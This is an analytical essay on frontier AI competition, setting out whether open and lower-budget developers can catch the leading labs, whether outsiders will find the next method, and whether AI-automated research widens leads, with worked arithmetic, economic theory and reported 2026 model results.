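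If an unbounded measure grows in a reasonably regular way, the gap closes if the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and persists otherwise. Taking the logarithm once turns exponential growth into a straight line. In the example above, the leader's line rises by 2.53 a year and the follower's by 1.44, so the ratio between them settles at 1.77. Taking the logarithm again turns that ratio into a difference, so the gap measured by log(log C) settles at 0.57.

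Very few useful measures grow as slowly as log(log C), which rises only from 3.8 to 4.5 when compute C goes from 10^20 to 10^40 FLOP. A score that gained the same number of points with every tenfold increase in compute would grow much faster, and the leader would pull further ahead on it every year.

Fogelson and his colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in jobs of that length. The other wants to hand over longer and longer jobs. The number of mistakes can't fall below zero, so a cheap model eventually serves the first engineer almost as well as the best one, while the second will always have a reason to pay for the leader's model.

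Their constants let us follow one pair of models on both measures. The constants come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and records how long each task takes a skilled person. Both developers start level with GPT-4 in March 2023. The length of task that the leader completes with a 50% success rate doubles every seven months, and the follower moves along the same path at 55% of the speed.

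| Measure | Year | Leader | Fixed budget | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on one-hour tasks | 5 | 95.8% | 69.3% | 26.5 points |
| Success on one-hour tasks | 10 | 99.97% | 97.4% | 2.6 points |
| Task length at 50% success | 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 35 hours |
| Task length at 50% success | 10 | 14,263 hours | 67 hours | about 14,200 hours |

By year ten the two models are nearly equal on one-hour tasks. But the leader's model can take on jobs that would take a person about seven working years, while the follower's is limited to jobs of less than two working weeks.

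Even on one-hour tasks, the follower fails about seven times as often as the leader in year five and about a hundred times as often in year ten. A company that ran 100,000 such tasks in year ten would have to deal with about 2,600 failures from the follower, compared with 26 from the leader. But the difference is hardly worth paying for if someone runs only three tasks a week and checks the results anyway.

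These figures are illustrations, and actual progress has been faster. The leader's line gives tasks of about six hours for September 2026, when Mozilla estimated about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Real followers are also closer to the leader than the one in the table. Mozilla estimated that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, while the developer on a fixed budget would by then have been behind by a factor of six. Task length was also doubling faster for open models, every 3.9 months compared with 5.5 for closed ones. Followers who raise their own spending can apparently keep up, at least for a while, even on a measure with no upper limit.

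Chess shows how more compute can keep improving a system but stop mattering for some uses. Chess programs may go on improving with more compute for a long time, and the stronger program will keep beating the weaker one. But a program running on a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so a person who only wants to beat humans gains nothing from a larger computer.

The distinction also matters for regulation. For some dangerous abilities, most of the harm becomes possible once a model crosses a threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. Limits on chips or training compute would delay the spread of such an ability but not prevent it. Gundlach and his colleagues call the period when only large companies have such models a "governance window", in which trusted organisations could develop safety procedures. Restricting compute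 could have a lasting effect where harm has no obvious ceiling, as with the number of targets an attacker can hit at once.

### Whether followers get the same improvements

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found that companies keep some methods to themselves. Some methods also help most at a scale that followers cannot afford. The argument overlooks both limits because it assumes that followers get every new method immediately and for free.

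Under the formula, if methods still improve by a factor of 3 a year for the leader but only 1.7 for the follower, the gap peaks at 38% of the starting reducible error instead of 21%, and in year ten it is 24% instead of 9%. If the follower gets better chips but no new methods, the gap peaks at 64% after six years and is still 58% in year ten. Fogelson and colleagues reply that the errors still converge in the long run as long as some progress is shared. That is correct, but a company can make a great deal of money before they converge.

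Leaders also share methods without meaning to, through departing staff and distillation. Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if the claims about distillation are true, open models largely rely on work that the closed companies paid for. Followers would then depend on the leaders' continued spending and on access to the leaders' models. According to Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter on open models, the leading companies will probably release their best models to outside developers later than they do now, partly to prevent distillation. This delay would lengthen the followers' lag even if the methods were no harder to discover.

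The argument also assumes that all models are learning the same thing. Gundlach and colleagues say models converge because they all learn from the same body of human text, which contains only so much to learn. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data change what a model learns, and they say they are unsure whether their result holds for models trained with these methods. This seems to me a bigger gap in the argument than the choice of exponent, since developers now use both methods heavily.

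### Whether the leaders can keep spending

No company can triple its training budget every year indefinitely. OpenAI's final training runs cost an estimated $500 million in 2024. If that figure tripled every year for ten years, it would reach about $30 trillion, roughly the annual output of the US economy.

A slowdown would mostly help the followers. If the leader in the first example stopped increasing its budget after five years, the gap in year ten would be 6% of the starting reducible error instead of 9%. Gundlach and colleagues tried several such paths and found that they made little difference, because by then extra compute was improving the leader's model very little. Measured by task length, the leader's advantage would stop growing as a ratio but would keep growing in hours as both models improved.

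Much of the leaders' spending goes on the experiments that produce new methods. If those experiments stop, the follower loses part of the yearly improvement it was supposed to benefit from. The formula treats growth in methods and growth in spending as independent, but they probably are not.

Fogelson and colleagues think the outcome depends on revenue. A company can justify exponential spending only while customers pay enough for the results, and customers will keep paying enough only if they value something that has no upper limit.

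### Whether second best is good enough

In 2025 most customers seemed to want the best models. The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied OpenRouter, a service developers use to send requests to many models. Open models reached about 90% of the closed models' performance at release and cost 87% less to run, yet they handled only 20% of the tokens, according to MIT Sloan. ITPro reported that closed models took about 96% of the revenue. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same service, found that even very large price differences shifted only part of the demand.

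Usage then shifted quickly toward open-weight models. On Vercel, which runs a similar service for businesses, their share of tokens rose from 11% in April 2026 to 29% in June (Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index*, 2026). *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the share reached 36% in July and 56% in August, the first majority.

Spending shifted much less than token use. In June, open-weight models' 29% of tokens accounted for under 4% of spending, so their average token cost at most about a tenth as much as a closed model's. Anthropic had 32% of the tokens and 61% of the spending that month, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. Vercel found that the open-weight share of spending more than doubled in July, but only to nearly 9%.

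Both services attract developers who can change models easily, and their data exclude people who subscribe to ChatGPT or buy directly from Anthropic, so the data probably overstate how readily the average customer would switch. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise".

Sernau was therefore right that free models would take over a great deal of work, but has so far been wrong about what people would pay for. Mozilla considers both free and closed models adequate for tasks that take a person less than eight hours, while closed models lead on longer ones. Interconnects argues that people who rely on coding agents will always pay for the best, because they can see that a better agent helps them get more done. A business that automates a narrow task instead looks for a model that is good enough and then has little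 reason to replace it.

Test scores can also understate the leader's advantage. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on a set of tests assembled by Cloutier and colleagues, but they preferred Fable for their daily work. They give two reasons: Anthropic has built better products around its model, and developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test.

Some customers care only about rank. If a government gives a contract to whichever model performs best, a developer with even a tiny lead wins the whole contract, and the convergence of scores doesn't help the loser. Fogelson and colleagues exclude such contests from their theorem because a developer's reward depends on its competitor's score as well as its own.

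Patience argues that free models limit what the leading companies can charge, even without winning much of the market. That would weaken the loop between revenue and better models, particularly for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI may be the more exposed of the two. The analyst Benedict Evans says that only 5% of its users pay and that 80% sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Has No Moat, No Tech Edge, No Lock-in*.

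## The view that the next large advance will come from outside

A third group of observers thinks today's methods will not be enough for the next large advance, and doubts that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind will find the replacement. Most of them expect the breakthrough to be a new idea, such as a better way for machines to learn. A few also expect an outsider to demonstrate it first, because they think the right idea will need very little compute.

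People reach this conclusion in three ways and often mix them. Some AI researchers argue that present methods will stop producing large advances. Some economists argue that successful companies neglect inventions that threaten their own products. Some people in AI safety argue that a far cheaper method exists and that a small group could find it. Any of these arguments can be right while the others are wrong. For example, present methods might stop producing large advances, and Google might still find the method that replaces them.

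### Whether present methods will run out

Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and now runs a new laboratory, Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that AI researchers tried many ideas from 2012 to 2020, then from about 2020 to 2025 mostly scaled up one method, pre-training. Companies liked it because more data and compute reliably produced a better model. But the supply of text is finite, and Sutskever doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what the models can do. He said present methods "will go some distance and then peter out".

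Sutskever's main complaint is that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less successful career than a classmate who practised for 100. He suspects that companies choose training tasks that resemble the public tests, so scores rise faster than usefulness.

He also gave a reason to think a better method exists. Evolution may have prepared people to see and walk, but it can't have prepared them for mathematics or programming, and they still learn these subjects from far fewer examples than a model needs. He thinks this suggests a general principle of learning that researchers haven't yet built into a machine. He expects a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, but acknowledges that brain cells may do more computing than people assume, which would make such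 a system harder to build.

Sutskever later clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). This makes the forecast harder to test, since continued progress no longer counts against it.

The results of 2026 at least rule out an early stall. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced new results on mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and an unreleased version of Claude made a major improvement on old work on the Riemann hypothesis. A proof of the hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. These discoveries came from the leaders' existing line of models. They are weaker evidence about generalisation, because mathematics suits reinforcement learning in that a program can often check the answer. The best models still fell short on Hong's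 office tasks, which is the gap Sutskever described.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to language models more fundamentally. In 2023 he called them "an off-ramp" on the road to human-level AI. One of his arguments is arithmetical. A language model writes one token after another, and if each has a probability e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

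P = (1 − e)^n

If e, the chance of an error in each token, is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of containing no errors, and one of 10,000 tokens has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. The formula assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Current models check their work and go back to fix mistakes, and they finish programming jobs that take a person many hours, so the argument is weaker now than when it was first made.

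LeCun's other argument, that text carries too little information about the physical world, has fared better. In 2024 he estimated that a large language model trains on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, while a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, fifty times as much. He wants machines to learn from video and from their own actions, and to predict what will happen in outline rather than every pixel or word. His argument implies that language models will remain poor at planning in the physical world and that another kind of neural network will overtake them there, a prediction that a proof in number theory does not test.

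Sara Hooker, who used to head the research group Cohere Labs, argues more narrowly in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. She cites small models that outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. Hooker had already asked "is bigger always better?" in an earlier essay on regulation, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) summarises the related point that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training error, not how well a model does the tasks people care about.

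Parameters are a poor stand-in for compute, though. By the usual approximation, a training run takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's makers used 3.5 trillion, which gives

- Llama-3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP
- Falcon 180B: 6 × (180 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

So the smaller model had 4% of the parameters but used 19% of the compute, which is still a large saving. But Falcon was also older, and both algorithmic progress and the argument about "meek" developers would lead us to expect a newer small model to beat an older large one.

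In her essay, Hooker predicts that extra training compute will yield smaller gains and that progress will come increasingly from better data and methods. The evidence since then is mixed. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which fits her prediction. But the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is enormous, so larger models still seem to do better than smaller ones from the same time. If Hooker is right, people with modest budgets can contribute more, though her argument doesn't rule out contributions from the leading companies.

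### How soon a replacement might come, and who could use it

Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that a new method is necessary, and asks how long it would take (Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*). He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted a years has a probability of

P = t ÷ (a + t)

of ending within the next t years. The transformer was nine years old in 2026. The chance of an equally large advance is therefore 50% within nine years and 25% within three. For an advance as large as deep learning itself, which Alexander dates to 2010, the 25% mark comes after about five years. The rule contains no information about AI, and the answer depends heavily on which past event one picks. It does show that "we need a new paradigm" and "it is a long way off" are separate claims.

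Alexander also thinks the leaders would exploit a new method quickly. Developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and the data centres now exist. As long as current models improve, the leaders have little reason to gamble on another method. He expects that if progress stopped, they would spend a few confused months trying existing proposals and then resume scaling.

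Sutskever disagrees that a newcomer needs a lot of compute. AlexNet, the image-recognition network he helped build in 2012, ran on two graphics chips, and he says no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 chips, equivalent to perhaps two of today's. He considers SSI's $3 billion enough to prove an idea, because larger companies spend most of the money they raise on serving customers and spread their research budgets across many products.

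Patel objected that OpenAI reportedly spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that such a budget is spread across many lines of work. If OpenAI divided $5 billion equally among five of them, each would get $1 billion a year. SSI could spend the same amount if it used up its funds in three years. Sutskever's argument therefore works if SSI concentrates on one good idea.

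Patel's other objection is that it is hard to pick the right idea. The transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it at increasing sizes. A laboratory with fifty ideas and little compute can't easily tell which one will keep working at larger sizes. Sutskever said that a sufficiently different method could be shown to work without the largest scale. That may be true, but it gives an investor little to check beforehand.

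He also expects the inventor to face competition. A new product would not reveal how it works, but it would show rivals that something different was possible, and they would start looking for it. If he is right, an outsider could have the idea and lead for a while, and the industry could still end up looking much as it does now.

### Why a successful company might pass up a new method

Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether a dominant company or a newcomer has more to gain from an invention. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow found that a monopolist gains less, because the invention would partly replace a profit it already earns. Jean Tirole later named this the replacement effect. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982, in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly*, that a monopolist also has to consider what happens if somebody else gets the invention.

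The same numbers can support both views. In a hypothetical case, a single leader earns $10 billion a year with its present method and would earn $12 billion with a new one. If an outsider owned the new method, the two companies would compete, prices would fall, and both would earn less than the leader earns alone.

| Owner of the new method | Leader's yearly profit | Outsider's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
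| Nobody | $10 billion | $0 |
| The leader | $12 billion | $0 |
| The outsider | $4 billion | $5 billion |

In Arrow's case, the leader believes that nobody else will find the method. The leader would gain $2 billion a year from finding it ($12 billion − $10 billion), while the outsider would gain $5 billion. If the research costs the equivalent of $3 billion a year, only the outsider has a reason to do it.

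Suppose instead the leader knows that the outsider will develop the method if the leader doesn't. The leader will then earn $12 billion if it gets the method first and $4 billion if the outsider does. The method is therefore worth $8 billion to the leader but only $5 billion to the outsider, so the leader will outspend the outsider. Gilbert and Newbery's condition is that one company alone earns more than two competitors earn together, and it holds here because $12 billion exceeds $4 billion + $5 billion.

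Most real cases lie in between. If p is the leader's estimate of the chance that an outsider will find the method, the leader's gain is

12 − [(1 − p) × 10 + p × 4] = 2 + 6p

in billions of dollars a year. It passes the outsider's $5 billion when p is above one half. The leader has the stronger incentive if it takes the threat seriously, and the weaker one if it doesn't.

The result changes if the new method is so good that the old one becomes worthless. The outsider would then take the whole $12 billion and the leader would get nothing. The leader's gain, 2 + 10p, is smaller than the outsider's $12 billion unless p is 1. Arrow's side of the argument is therefore stronger for radical inventions, the kind Sutskever and LeCun have in mind.

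Two features of AI weaken the replacement effect. The field has three leading companies rather than one, and each can expect the other two to pursue anything promising, which raises p. Compute, their most expensive asset, would probably still be useful with a new method, so they would not have to write it off.

Gilbert and Newbery assume a patent that only one company can hold, but AI methods leak. If the leader can copy the new method after six months, the outsider earns about $2.5 billion in that time instead of $5 billion every year, and then has to compete with a company that has far more customers. Easy copying also lets the leader wait for an outsider to develop the method.

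The two could also make a deal. Both would be better off at any price worth between $5 billion and $8 billion a year, so the theory predicts that leaders will often buy what outsiders invent. Sutskever told Patel that Meta tried to buy SSI while SSI was raising money at a $32 billion valuation. He refused, but his co-founder left for Meta. In such a case, whether a leader gets the outsider's idea depends partly on what the founders want.

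### When a leader invests and still fails

Incentives are only part of the explanation, because companies sometimes invest heavily in the next technology and still fail. In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark described how this happens. An architectural innovation keeps a product's main components but changes how they work together. A company's departments, habits of communication and ways of solving problems develop around the old arrangement, so its engineers tend to miss what has changed.

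Their evidence came from the makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that shine light through a patterned mask to print circuits on silicon wafers. Kasper Instruments had about half the market for contact aligners, which press the mask against the wafer. In the 1970s the industry moved to proximity aligners, which hold the two slightly apart. Kasper sold many machines that could do this, but customers rarely used the feature. Its engineers treated the new machine as a contact aligner with a gap, although the gap changed the demands on several other parts. When Canon introduced a successful proximity aligner, Kasper's engineers examined it and dismissed it as a copy of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981. The leading firm changed in nearly every generation of the equipment, even though established firms usually invested heavily in the next one.

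For AI, the nearest equivalent might be a system that never stops learning. Sutskever imagines releasing something like a bright fifteen-year-old that learns each job by doing it. Such a system could use ordinary chips and neural networks, but it would combine training with serving customers, and the leading companies have built their organisations and safety checks around finished models. Still, these companies have already adapted to one big change in how models are trained, while Kasper never managed a comparable change. Sutskever had heard that by late 2025 they were using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, although this evidence is second-hand.

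Clayton Christensen argued in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) that established companies can lose their markets to newcomers by listening to their best customers. In the early 1980s, makers of 8-inch disk drives sold to minicomputer manufacturers, who wanted more storage. The new 5.25-inch drives held about 10 megabytes instead of 60 and cost four times as much per megabyte, so these manufacturers had no use for them. Desktop computer makers did, because the drives were smaller and cheaper per unit. By the time the small drives had improved enough for minicomputers, newcomers controlled the market.

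Open-weight models resemble those drives in some ways. On services such as Vercel's, they handle much of the work but account for little of the spending. If Christensen's pattern held, their makers would move into the more demanding work that the leaders now sell. But these models use much the same methods as the leaders' own, so they could upset the market without introducing any new idea.

Christensen also found that established companies usually win when an innovation makes a product better for its existing customers. A method that wrote more reliable software from the start would be such an innovation, and the leaders' best customers would ask for it. His theory therefore favours outsiders mainly when the new method starts out worse on the measures that leaders watch. However, when Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked experts in 2015 about 77 of the cases that Christensen and a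 co-author had cited, only seven fitted all four of the theory's main elements.

### Small teams and disruptive papers

Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) provided the largest body of data that bears on the question, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. They covered more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. For each paper they looked at later papers and counted three groups: those that cite it but none of its references (i), those that cite both (j), and those that cite only its references (k). The score is

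D = (i − j) ÷ (i + j + k)

If 50 later papers cite a paper but not its references, 20 cite both and 30 cite only the references, D is (50 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0.3. A score near 1 means later authors treat the paper as a new starting point, and a score near −1 means they treat it as a development of earlier work.

As teams grew from one member to fifty, the disruptiveness of the average paper fell by about 70 percentiles, that of the average patent by 30 and that of the average software project by 50. People working alone were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to write one among the 5% most disruptive. Most of the difference appeared when the same people moved between small and large teams, so it can't be explained simply by unusual people preferring to work alone.

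D is a limited measure of breakthroughs. It depends on citation habits, and the longer a paper's reference list, the more chances later authors have to cite one of those references alongside the paper. D also doesn't measure whether anyone could turn the idea into a working product, and the data end before AI research became so expensive.

More importantly, small teams can work inside the leading companies. Eight people wrote the transformer paper, and Google employed nearly all of them. A leading company can run dozens of small groups and devote a data centre to the best idea. Wu and his colleagues' findings are a good reason to doubt that a larger research staff produces proportionally more new ideas, but they do not show whether small teams should be inside or outside these companies.

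### A cheap method that a small group could find

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, expects the most extreme version of this outcome. His June 2025 post *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that someone will find a different kind of learning algorithm and that it will go from obscurity to far beyond human ability in at most two years. "Foom" is the field's slang for a jump of this kind. In this scenario, the new idea and its first demonstration would come almost together, and neither would require a large company.

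Byrnes takes the human brain as proof that at least one powerful learning method remains undiscovered. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he thinks they all run more or less one learning algorithm. The algorithm can't be very complicated, because the instructions for the whole body fit into about 25,000 genes. Yet people with that one design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors had needed, and nobody knows how the cortex does it.

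Byrnes expects an algorithm like the brain's to be cheap to train. In his account, language models gain a great deal of ability quickly by imitating human text, but this leaves them with a ceiling near existing human knowledge, and companies then use enormous amounts of compute and engineering to push them further. An algorithm like the brain's would work things out for itself. Byrnes guesses that it would need a thousandth of the training compute of a leading language model of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a thousandth of that would take ten H100s about 70 days at a third of their peak speed. By his estimate, tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford to train such a system once the method was known.

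The leaders might miss it because it would look useless for most of its development. Early in its development, a language model can already repeat what people know. A brain-like system would have to learn everything from scratch, and would attract little attention or money until it could do something that language models couldn't. Byrnes thinks it would by then be only 0 to 30 person-years of work away from superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost everything. He puts the arrival at "probably 5 to 25 years" from 2025, and says nobody really knows.

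Readers raised serious objections to the post, the most detailed being that a crude version of the new method would appear first and would need far more compute than the final one. Whoever has large data centres could make the crude version useful, perhaps by combining it with a language model. On this account, someone with a big cluster would automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. That would favour the leading companies even if Byrnes is right about the brain.

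The same commenter argued that a simple idea can still take a long time to develop. Thirty pages might be enough to explain the core of a modern language model, but getting there took years of research. Another reader argued that evolution can keep a change only if it is useful straight away, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of separate improvements, perhaps twenty, each of which might be hard to discover and valuable by itself. A third replied that the order matters, because someone who copies a steam engine part by part may get no motion until the last piece is in place. Byrnes similarly answered that partial versions may work a little, but not well enough to do anything that existing AI can't, so few people would notice them.

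Byrnes also compared language models to early programs for the board game Go, and the future method he expects to AlphaGo and its successors, which played far better. The commenter answered that even AlphaGo's descendants needed perhaps 30 to 300 times more compute to get from the level of a skilled amateur to well beyond the best professionals. And if language models are like the older programs, they will do a great deal of human work before anything replaces them. The comparison also works against the expectation that an outsider will win, because AlphaGo came from DeepMind, which Google had bought two years before the program's famous 2016 match.

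Byrnes stood by the post in February 2026, after studying how language models had become more efficient. He had expected language models to remain research aids, in the same category as programming tools and search engines, and had used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a problem can stay unsolved for a long time despite a large reward. AI of the existing kind has since helped to solve that problem, which weakens his forecast about what language models can do. It doesn't weaken the argument from the brain, because the success of a costly method doesn't show that no cheaper one exists.

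This argument rests almost entirely on Byrnes' reading of neuroscience, and he says in the post that he will not defend his compute estimate there. A better algorithm plausibly exists, but there is much less support for the claim that it will need little compute from the beginning, and a small group's chances depend on that claim.

### What would count against this view

Alexander expects the leading companies to repeatedly put outside ideas into products before the inventors can. If they do, the advance would come from outside only in the narrowest sense. The test is to date each important method's first publication, first convincing demonstration at scale and first widely used product. If outsiders are first only to publish, they have supplied ideas for other companies' products.

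Leading companies hiring outside researchers or buying their startups would also count against this view, particularly if it happened early. If Sutskever had accepted Meta's offer to buy SSI, anything SSI later discovered would have belonged to one of the largest owners of compute. A pattern of such sales would support Gilbert and Newbery's argument over Arrow's. Outsiders would still have contributed, because the leaders would be paying for ideas they had failed to produce themselves.

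Some advocates of outside research doubt that it can succeed without help. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues that scarcity can lead researchers to designs that leading companies overlook (Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*). But he also warns that universities have little access to systems built on their own discoveries, and he wants a shared research institution with frontier-scale compute and access to the best models. Outsiders would have less need for such an institution if small budgets were enough.

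Present methods could also keep working. A language model that founded a company and built it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help would refute Byrnes's claim that such models will never do this. One that learned a new trade from a few days' experience would answer most of Sutskever's complaint. And if a leading company's own models discovered the next method, outsiders would have no advantage even though a new idea had been needed.

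An outsider demonstrating a capability that the leading companies tried and failed to match for a year or more would support this view. We have not yet seen this, which is stronger evidence against Christensen's pattern, in which a newcomer improves publicly for years, than against Byrnes, who expects almost no warning.

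## The view that AI doing research will widen the leaders' lead

People who hold the fourth view expect AI to find the next methods, and the leaders' AI to find them first. Leading companies usually have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell, so everyone else has to work with weaker tools. If a leading company uses its in-house model for AI research, it builds the next model sooner, and that model is even better at research.

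The breakthroughs that matter most for this view are new ideas about how to build AI, but most of the public evidence concerns discoveries that people have made with AI in mathematics and other sciences.

### How AI research could speed itself up

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI might change society, has modelled this process. Its papers are about AI that can do all the work of AI research, which it calls ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation). Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that such AI could set off a runaway loop even if nobody built any more chips.

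Whether the loop keeps speeding up depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose a company takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its software. It can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months, and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. If each needs three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. Progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the last. Eth and Davidson think past improvements in algorithms suggest that progress could speed up despite the growing difficulty.

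This calculation ignores experiments, which also need chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore treats software progress as the product of two inputs, the labour of designing better algorithms and the compute for testing them. It holds the compute fixed and lets the labour grow as the software improves. Twice as many researchers sharing the same chips will get less than twice as much done. If they get only 1.41 times as much done, the second doubling in the example takes 12.7 months instead of 9, and the loop no longer accelerates.

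*How quick and big* takes a position between the sceptics and those who expect an explosion. It forecasts a significant extra acceleration around the time AI surpasses the best humans across much of science and engineering, but acknowledges that its results depend heavily on guesswork and subjective judgement.

### How much research AI already does

The leading companies are still some way from ASARA, but they use AI in much of their research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University, describes AI systems as increasingly integral to these companies' research. It notes that some observers take this as evidence that full automation is on the way.

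In September 2026 Google presented ScientistTwo, a group of AI agents that takes a research problem from a human expert, forms hypotheses, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 027*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, that its papers scored higher than human papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences. But AI reviewers gave the scores, so the result may partly reflect the reviewers' biases. OpenAI now tests its models for the ability to improve AI, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on those tests and on the models' use inside the company.

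Companies like to report the share of their code that AI writes, which is easy to count but a poor guide to research speed. If AI takes over a fraction f of the time that a project needs, and does that part k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/k)

If programming takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project runs 1.56 times as fast. Even if programming took no time, the project would run only 1.67 times as fast. A company whose AI writes every line of code may therefore still work less than twice as fast as before, because its researchers still have to choose experiments, wait for them to finish and work out what the results mean.

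### What different research speeds do to a lead

A small difference in research speed can add up. Imagine a follower that is four months behind the leader, counting in months of progress at the speed the companies would manage without AI. The leader's AI doubles its research speed, and the follower's multiplies its own by 1.6. In a year the leader makes 24 months of progress and the follower 19.2, so the gap grows to

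4 + 24 − 19.2 = 8.8 months

At the start, the follower needed 4 ÷ 1.6 = 2.5 months to reach the point where the leader then stood. After a year it needs 8.8 ÷ 1.6 = 5.5 months. The result changes a good deal with the follower's speed:

| Follower's research speed (leader's is 2) | Gap after a year, in months of unaided progress | Time to cover the gap at the start | Time to cover the gap after a year |
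|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13.6 | 3.3 months | 11.3 months |
| 1.6 | 8.8 | 2.5 months | 5.5 months |
| 1.9 | 5.2 | 2.1 months | 2.7 months |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 months | 2.0 months |

These figures assume that AI speeds up everything. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software and half to more compute. If AI speeds up only the software half, the leader moves at 1.5 times the original pace and the follower at 1.3 times. The gap then grows to 6.4 months of progress at the original pace, which the follower needs 4.9 months to cover.

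The example also assumes that the follower stays at 1.6 however good its AI becomes, and its result depends mostly on that assumption. After two and a half months, the follower's AI is as good as the leader's was at the start, when the leader was already working at double speed.

Suppose instead that each company's speed depends only on the quality of its own AI. The leader again starts at 2 times the unaided speed and the follower at 1.6, and each company's multiple rises by 0.1 for every month's worth of unaided progress it makes. After a year the multiples are 6.6 and 5.3, and the gap has more than tripled, to 13.3 months of unaided progress. The follower still needs only 2.2 months to cover it, the same as at the start, because it goes through the same stages as the leader 2.2 months later.

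A feedback loop can thus make a lead much larger without making it last longer. For the lead to last longer too, the leader must get more research out of equally good AI by running more copies of it, doing more experiments or using methods the follower doesn't know. A two-month lead could still be very valuable if the leader made a year's worth of progress in that time.

### Discoveries from unreleased models

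The companies rarely disclose how fast their research is going, but they have published a lot of mathematics. That work gives some idea of how good their unreleased models are and who gets to use them.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which dates from 1946 and concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes it as the first somewhat famous problem resolved by a language model. Ten more results followed on 1 August from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of the tokens at roughly $2,000 at public prices, apparently for all ten results, though Willison took it to mean $2,000 each. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not said how often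 it had spent that much without getting a result.

Anthropic's staff had a similar advantage. In August Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had improved a related result. The hypothesis is about the zeros of a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%.

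OpenAI made its largest known effort in September, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Its AI agents proved that a flow that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time if a suitable smooth force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company, which had been training a new model since 28 August, set groups of agents to work on several famous problems on 1 September. When about 100 agents solved a related problem without viscosity, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and passed the best insights between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents had the proof 88 hours after the start.

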